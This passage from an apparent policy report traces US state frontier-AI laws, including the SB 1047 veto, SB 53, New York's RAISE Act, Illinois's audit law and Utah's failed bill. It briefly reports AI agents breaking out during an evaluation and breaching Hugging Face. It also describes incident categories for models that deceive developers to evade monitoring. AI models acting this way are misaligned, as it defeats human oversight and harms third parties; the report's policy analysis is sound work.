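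In their letter, they argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", so there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They also expected developers to stop publishing their models because of the bill, which would entrench the largest firms, while anyone could still download an open model released in another state. They added that America's lead over China was not guaranteed. However, they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting.

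Bengio and colleagues partly answered the point about other states. The bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, and few large companies would abandon a market of that size. It would not have reached a foreign developer with no business there. Requiring companies to run and record tests would presumably have helped improve the weak science of testing, but it would also have attached legal consequences to poor tests before the science improved.

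### Anthropic's conditional letter

Anthropic (2024) had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and judged the August version to be about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

Amodei valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, because nothing then stopped them from making misleading claims about their tests. He also approved of tying liability to the quality of the plan. He reasoned that if the law required only transparency, a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. He therefore thought stronger incentives were needed, though he preferred liability, insurance or private regulators to detailed rules.

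He remained worried about enforcement before any harm occurred, because the attorney general could still seek an early injunction and auditors would have to measure something as vague as "reasonable care". He also thought the deadline for reporting incidents was too short and objected to requiring cloud providers to check their customers. He attributed much of the opposition to the bill's supporters, who he thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

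### The veto message, claim by claim

Newsom (2024) conceded more to the bill's supporters than its opponents had. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He then gave several reasons for vetoing this bill.

Newsom's main objection was that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He was right that the bill had a gap. The state could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the $100 million condition, so a cheap model would have stayed exempt even if officials learned it was dangerous. Still, the gap is an odd reason to prefer no law at all, since the obvious remedy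 is to cover more models. Compute was also only an initial filter, which is the use that Heim and Koessler defend. Whether developers could release a model then depended on its actual risk, which Newsom wanted to be the basis for regulation.

He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where people would use the model or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This argument, which is close to Ng's, is a good one against laws on hiring or credit, where the harm depends on the use, but it works less well for weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window, and the developer has no way to sell only the harmless uses. The bill would have required a company to assess a large model before using it even for something trivial,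 but because the assessment was of the model, the company would not have had to repeat it for every function.

Newsom also said the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the accusation "patently absurd" because leading researchers had helped write the bill. Their reputation doesn't show whether the tests were ready, and Lofgren and Eshoo had argued in more detail than Newsom that they were not. The bill's text is a better answer to Newsom, since it told developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's own rules to be consistent with it.

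Newsom's last objection was that a framework must keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was more flexible than this objection implied, because companies would have written their own protocols and reviewed them every year, and officials would have updated the thresholds and guidance. Amodei had recommended outside auditors, incentives and procedural duties as ways to keep regulation adaptable, and the bill included all three.

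Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that regulated models by how they are used, which would cover some small models and exempt many functions of large ones. He did not propose such a law in his veto message.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047. If he had thought that threshold was a fatal flaw, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. He may have changed his mind in the intervening year, but the clearer difference is that SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required independent audits, and SB 53 does neither. His doubts about imposing binding consequences before the science had matured therefore explain more of the veto than his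 doubts about regulating models by size.

Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's objections while he could still amend the bill, which implies that Newsom's office had not offered them. If Newsom wanted a wider threshold, he could have asked for one. But he often declines to discuss pending bills, so his silence is weak evidence that he had motives other than those he stated.

Teri Olle, of the sponsor Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce had all opposed the bill or raised concerns, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. At a Salesforce conference in mid-September, he had said he worried about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. The industry's economic argument clearly mattered to him,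 but it is harder to establish whether he yielded to pressure or simply agreed. He rejected OpenAI's position that regulation should be left to Washington, and that same month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including one that requires developers to describe their training data.

Opposition from Democrats in Congress may have made a veto easier, because it let a Democratic governor refuse a popular bill without appearing to side only with companies. Newsom's points about evidence and innovation resemble theirs, but he rejected Lofgren and Eshoo's view that California should defer to Congress and expressly defended the state's right to act alone. Lofgren and Eshoo's letter also failed to persuade its recipient, Rivas, who voted for the bill nine days later.

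No public document shows that a company or a member of Congress changed Newsom's mind. Most plausibly, he was already reluctant to put heavy obligations on California's most valuable industry, and opposition from respected researchers and his own party made a veto politically easier.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to help California develop "workable guardrails". According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Li was among them. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group in the next legislative session.

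## California's SB 53, the transparency law that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead an expert group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener used its recommendations to expand his smaller bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

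### What the working group recommended

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. In response, the working group proposed making companies supply the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called this approach "trust but verify". Developers know their own models best, so the state would let them design their precautions, require them to disclose what they did and found, and keep some means of checking. The group cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, to warn what can happen when only the companies hold the evidence.

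The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, traced the bill's main duties to four of the group's recommendations, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025):

- Developers should disclose the risks they find and how they reduce them.
- They should publish the results of the tests that they or outsiders run before release.
- The state should require developers to report harmful incidents, and let users report them too.
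- Whistleblower protection should extend to dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law.

The group also wanted thresholds that the state could revise, or replace if a better measure than computing power emerged, and it discussed independent evaluation at length. SB 53 only partly follows the group on thresholds and independent evaluation.

### How the bill passed

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener did not announce the disclosure duties until 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The unanimous vote therefore does not show how much support there was for regulating frontier developers.

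The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but amendments of 5 September then weakened it. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, the attorney general lost the power to revise who the law covers, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

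The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. Senate analysts recorded the vote as 45 to 7 before the roll call was available, but FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favour, presumably because some added their votes later. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The lighter bill did no better in the Senate than SB 1047, which passed there by 30 to 9. However, its 59 votes in the Assembly were 11 more than SB 1047 received, and the governor signed it.

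Anthropic, which had hesitantly supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 in September. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company would have preferred a federal law but did not think AI development would pause until Washington acted. SB 53 partly addresses Amodei's earlier worry about pure transparency laws, because a company must now follow its plan, though the plan can still be weak. Unions, the University of California and the California Democratic Party also backed the bill.

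Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, though the Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the September changes. OpenAI also lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

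In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), Newsom said the law protected communities while letting the industry thrive. Wiener thanked the administration for helping to refine the bill, help he had implied it did not provide in 2024. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, whose report the law was supposed to implement, wrote in measured terms that it "moves us towards" their principles.

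### What the law requires

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those above the 10^26 threshold whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if one does, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can withdraw a commitment as long as it does so publicly.

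SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can include this information in a system card, the technical document they already publish with most models. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

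**Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
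- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last kind can arise before anyone has come to harm.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish or silence a protected employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

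SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments because the protection is so narrow. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection under either law, and the working group had singled out that case.

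### The two California bills compared

| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations | Kept, without the cost test |
| Revenue test | None | Heavier duties above $500 million | Added |
| Safety plan | Published, and detailed enough for outsiders to check | Published, and binding on the company | Kept, with fewer required contents |
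| Tests before release | Required, with records that outsiders could use to repeat them | None prescribed; published summaries of the company's own assessments | Summary kept, test rules dropped |
| Release gate | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | Dropped |
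| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | None | Dropped |
| Internal use | Restricted if the risk is unreasonable | Confidential risk summaries to the state | Restriction replaced by reporting |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, mostly after harm | Kept, but narrower |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including those working on smaller models | Employees who handle safety risks | Kept, but narrower |
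| Revising thresholds | A state agency resets the compute figures | The Department of Technology advises the legislature | Weakened |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if the state funds it | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Lowered, but available without harm |

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million regardless of the model's cost. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a $100 million model and $100 million for a $1 billion model.

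SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 after a disaster, but stronger when a company skips a precaution promised in its published plan and no one is hurt. In that case, the company would have risked only a court order under SB 1047, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the amount owed by a company that breaks several promises would depend on how a court counts them. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company above the compute threshold has reporting duties but faces no fine under SB 53 for ignoring them.

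### The first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though inconsistently. The practical change was that a company could now be fined for departing from its framework, and within six weeks a watchdog accused OpenAI of doing so.

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, claimed that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

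OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of autonomy, only proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another of the law's sponsors, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

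SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would not in itself be a defence for OpenAI, though it might reduce the penalty. But OpenAI wrote the framework that a court would have to interpret, and it can make the next version vaguer. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The reporting duty failed a harder test in July, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is unsurprising given the law's definitions, since no deaths or injuries were reported and the harm was far below the billion-dollar mark. Only the clause on deceptive models could plausibly have applied, and it requires a material increase in catastrophic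 risk.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have kept the original bill. He has a good case on reporting, since SB 1047 also required developers to report incidents that only raised the risk of critical harm. His case on prevention is weaker, because the bill's restrictions on release exempted evaluations and the agents broke out during one. The security and shutdown rules that applied before training would have been more relevant, though nobody can know whether they would have stopped the attack.

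The number of incidents developers have reported is not public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is not required to give the legislature its first anonymised summary until 2027. The attorney general's yearly summaries of whistleblower reports also start in 2027.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to compliance with California laws generally and does not name SB 53, so the case may rest on other statutes. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its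 AI models*. By early December the state had announced no penalty under SB 53. The department had told legislators it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to enforce the law.

In August, OpenAI itself proposed making SB 53 stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, and to strengthen their own security throughout development. These requirements would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors might struggle to bear the costs. OpenAI may want both better safety and an advantage over those competitors.

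### A first step, or the price of a signature

People who see SB 53 as a beginning argue that it produces the evidence stricter rules would depend on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls it "a critical first step" and lists what California still has to do, including building up independent evaluation and making sure the state hears about serious incidents. Its thirteen authors know the law well, but some have a stake in it. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, has moved to Anthropic, and another author now works for the office that receives the incident reports. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as Newsom hoped when he described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

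SB 53 does not let officials verify companies' claims by inspecting a model, repeating a company's tests or sending in an auditor. The Office of Emergency Services reads what companies send it, and the attorney general can investigate and sue. After a year, the public evidence the law has produced consists largely of documents that companies were already publishing, and what the state learned in confidence has not been made public.

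The opposite reading is that Wiener gave up the parts that mattered to get the bill signed. Winshell (2025) argued in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law and that it traded away safety and liability provisions. The audit clause is the best evidence for this. Committee members had approved a bill that contained the clause, and no recorded vote went against it before the September amendments removed it to satisfy opponents. Newsom's aides helped refine the bill, but no public record shows whether he would have vetoed a version with audits.

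Wiener could not have traded away the release gate in 2025, because it had already failed with SB 1047. SB 53 bars cities and counties from writing their own stricter rules, but it leaves the state free to do so. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that further legislation may be needed, and it can amend the law at any time.

In February 2026 Wiener thought it too early to judge the law and predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Audits returned sooner, in a different form, when Newsom signed two bills in September that establish standards for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. He also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, two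 years after vetoing a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

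## New York's RAISE Act and the state audit laws of 2026

Less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a similar restriction on releasing AI models. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, wrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text.

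### The bill that both houses passed

In June 2025 the legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, the same test as SB 1047. It also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. This partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, so a start-up that distilled someone else's model would have been exempt.

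Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and keep records of its tests. The bill prohibited deployment if it would still create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. As under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court.

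The attorney general could have sought civil penalties even if no one had been harmed, which the final text of SB 1047 did not allow. New York's legislators had already dropped the earlier print's requirement for a yearly independent audit, and the version they passed required only a yearly review by the company itself.

IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the Senate passed the bill on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, while Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws.

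### What Hochul changed

Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. She and the legislators agreed to pass a chapter amendment in the new year. She signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

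The New York State Senate (2026) printed the replacement bill on 8 January. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). It repeals the June text and substitutes one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
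| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release gate | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Tests | Records that outsiders could use to repeat them | Published summaries of the company's own assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, mostly after harm |
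| Reports go to | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The June text was due to take effect around 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so New York may have had a release gate in law for about a week.

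Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to the release gate, because the June text did not define an unreasonable risk and developers could not have known in advance how a court would interpret the phrase. But the complaint does not explain why the maximum penalties were cut by 90 percent, since a smaller fine does not make a vague duty clearer. The lower fines, which followed months of lobbying, suggest that the cost to companies also mattered to her. In both California and New York, legislators voted for a release gate and the governor blocked it.

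The change to incident reporting attracted less attention than the removal of the deployment restriction, but it could matter sooner. The June text would have required developers to report a model acting on its own initiative if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses SB 53's four kinds of incident, three of which require that someone has already suffered harm. California decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition, so New York would probably have to reach the same conclusion about a similar breach in 2027. The June wording would have given New York a stronger basis for requiring a report.

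The final law is still stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million instead of $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls some of the provisions "a marked departure" from California's. It also points to the new office's power to make rules. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without a new act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on changes. This power covers information, so the office probably could not use it to bring back the release gate.

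New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Companies renew the statement every two years and share the cost of running the office. The requirement resembles a licence, but the law gives the office no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Unlike SB 53, the law does not protect whistleblowers.

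Bores said the law "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Gounardes has since proposed going further. One of his bills, on the New York State Senate's website, concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a developer follows its own framework. Another, introduced in May 2026, would make the new office set minimum standards for those frameworks by July 2028, according to the New York State Senate (2026). That would address the main weakness New York's law shares with California's, that a company can comply with a weak plan.

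### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement, which New York's legislators had dropped and California's had removed from SB 53. *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Airia, reports that Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed on 27 May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the breach cannot explain why the law passed.

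Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary for government buyers of technology, adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

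From January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also file a disclosure statement, as in New York. They do not have to publish a safety framework until 2028, when the audits also begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can sue.

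Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework had no access to the company's internal records. An auditor in Illinois should be able to see such records and reach a conclusion. But the company would choose and pay its auditor, a conflict of interest that also exists in financial auditing. The rule against financial ties reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

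The law also had Republican support. No House Republican voted against it. *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, quotes its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, calling it bipartisan. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), from the Illinois Senate Republicans, explains the audit and reporting duties to voters without criticising them.

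### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 is voluntary, and AB 1405 sets rules for auditors. Neither appears to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although news headlines said that the two laws required audits.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 changed a great deal in 19 months. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), his 2025 version would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits over harm caused by certified models. Fathom, the outside group that sponsored the bill, was promoting inspection by private verifiers instead of a state agency.

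By January 2026 McNerney had rewritten the bill around a state commission, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with California law and a more demanding set for systems that substantially exceed it. The commission was later dropped too, leaving a short act on "independent verification organizations". LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly passed this version on 30 August by 67 votes to 6.

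Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency sets requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convenes working groups to identify safety standards. Developers can then choose to have a verifier assess their models. McNerney says this carries out a recommendation of Newsom's expert group (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

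The safe harbour appears to be gone. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the act only adds a chapter to the Government Code, which organises state agencies, and changes nothing in the Civil Code, where a presumption about liability would normally belong. McNerney's summary lists four functions, none of which concerns lawsuits. A company could still show a court a favourable assessment as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, but the judge would not have to presume anything from it. A developer therefore has much less reason to volunteer for assessment.

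AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier version that set minimum standards for audits conducted under any state statute. California's legislators have not enacted mandatory audits, but that approach would let a later law require frontier audits without first defining a proper auditor.

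Virginia's governor approved a framework for independent verification organisations on 8 April 2026, and it took effect that July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Virginia therefore has a better claim to the first such law than SB 813, which McNerney's office calls the first of its kind in the nation.

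In September 2026, Newsom approved a market in voluntary assessments and rules for the people who sell them. This does not show that he would now accept the compulsory audits he vetoed in 2024.

### Utah's disclosure bill

Utah's House Bill 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), follows SB 53 in most respects. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work in sales at Google, introduced it in January 2026. It would have required developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan, comply with it, and report incidents within 15 days. It had no release gate or audit requirement. The maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York and Illinois.

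Fiefia's bill went beyond SB 53 in three ways. Companies with large chatbots that children were likely to use would have had to publish a child protection plan. The theft of a model's weights would have counted as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would a loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill would have extended whistleblower protection beyond safety staff to a developer's other employees. The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, notes that employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for double back pay.

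A House committee approved the bill on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On 5 February the House "circled" it, which means members set it aside on the calendar without a vote. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Axios obtained the letter, and its *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter gave no legal grounds. A source told Axios that officials had pressed Fiefia for two weeks to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

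The dates in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) show that the majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill before the letter arrived, so the letter cannot have caused the delay. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead places his motion days after the letter. The private pressure may have caused the delay, since it began around the start of February. The letter more plausibly explains why the House never took the bill up again. The bill went back to the rules committee on 3 March, and the House filed it among its failed bills three days later.

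The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). The bill's text gives little support for that reading, since it imposed duties on companies and expressly excluded the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Cabrera also describes an objection among Republican leaders that regulating AI development could drive companies abroad. Fiefia replied in committee that the bill would not regulate development and would only require companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents.

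The legislative record shows that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that it died in the Senate. The confusion probably comes from Fiefia's other AI bill that session, HB 438, which would have set rules for companion chatbots. It passed the House 68 to 1 and then failed in the Senate 12 to 15, according to PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026).

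### Why the outcomes differed

The bills' content does not explain why Illinois's passed and Utah's failed. Illinois's bill required more of the same kind of company, with the same maximum penalties, and no member of the Illinois House voted against it. Utah's bill did not require an audit, and it never got a floor vote.

Party politics is the most obvious difference. Trump's order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, but Democratic governors had little to lose politically by defying him, and Hochul did so within a week. Utah's Republican leaders would have had to defy a president of their own party. Axios noted that the order named only Colorado, which led people to expect the administration to challenge Democratic states. The administration's first known intervention against a frontier bill was in a Republican state, where a letter was likely to work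 without a lawsuit.

Utah is only one case, however, and the defeat of HB 438, the chatbot bill, weakens this explanation. The House speaker backed HB 438 even while siding with the White House on HB 286, and the Senate still rejected the chatbot bill. Senators may have had their own doubts about regulating AI companies, in which case HB 286 could have failed there even without the letter.

Audits allow a cleaner comparison, because California, New York and Illinois all considered requiring them while Democrats held the legislature and the governorship. In September 2025 California's legislators removed an audit requirement that would not have started until 2030. Eight months later Illinois passed one that starts in 2028. The largest AI developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and they matter far more to California's tax revenue and politics than to Illinois's. By 2026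 they were also writing frameworks to comply with SB 53, so an Illinois audit would check existing documents instead of adding a new system of rules. Either reason could explain why California and Illinois differed. The second reason also fits New York, whose legislators dropped their audit requirement before SB 53 became law, but three states are too few to settle the question.

Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia won the June 2026 Republican primary for a Utah Senate seat, beating a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many factors affect a primary, but Republican voters evidently did not reject him over the bill.

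## Licensing, federal approval and superintelligence bans in Congress

The states that acted settled for published safety plans and, in Illinois, audits. Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules, including licences, government review before release and a ban on superintelligence. None of these proposals has got past the committee stage.

### Altman's request and the framework of 2023

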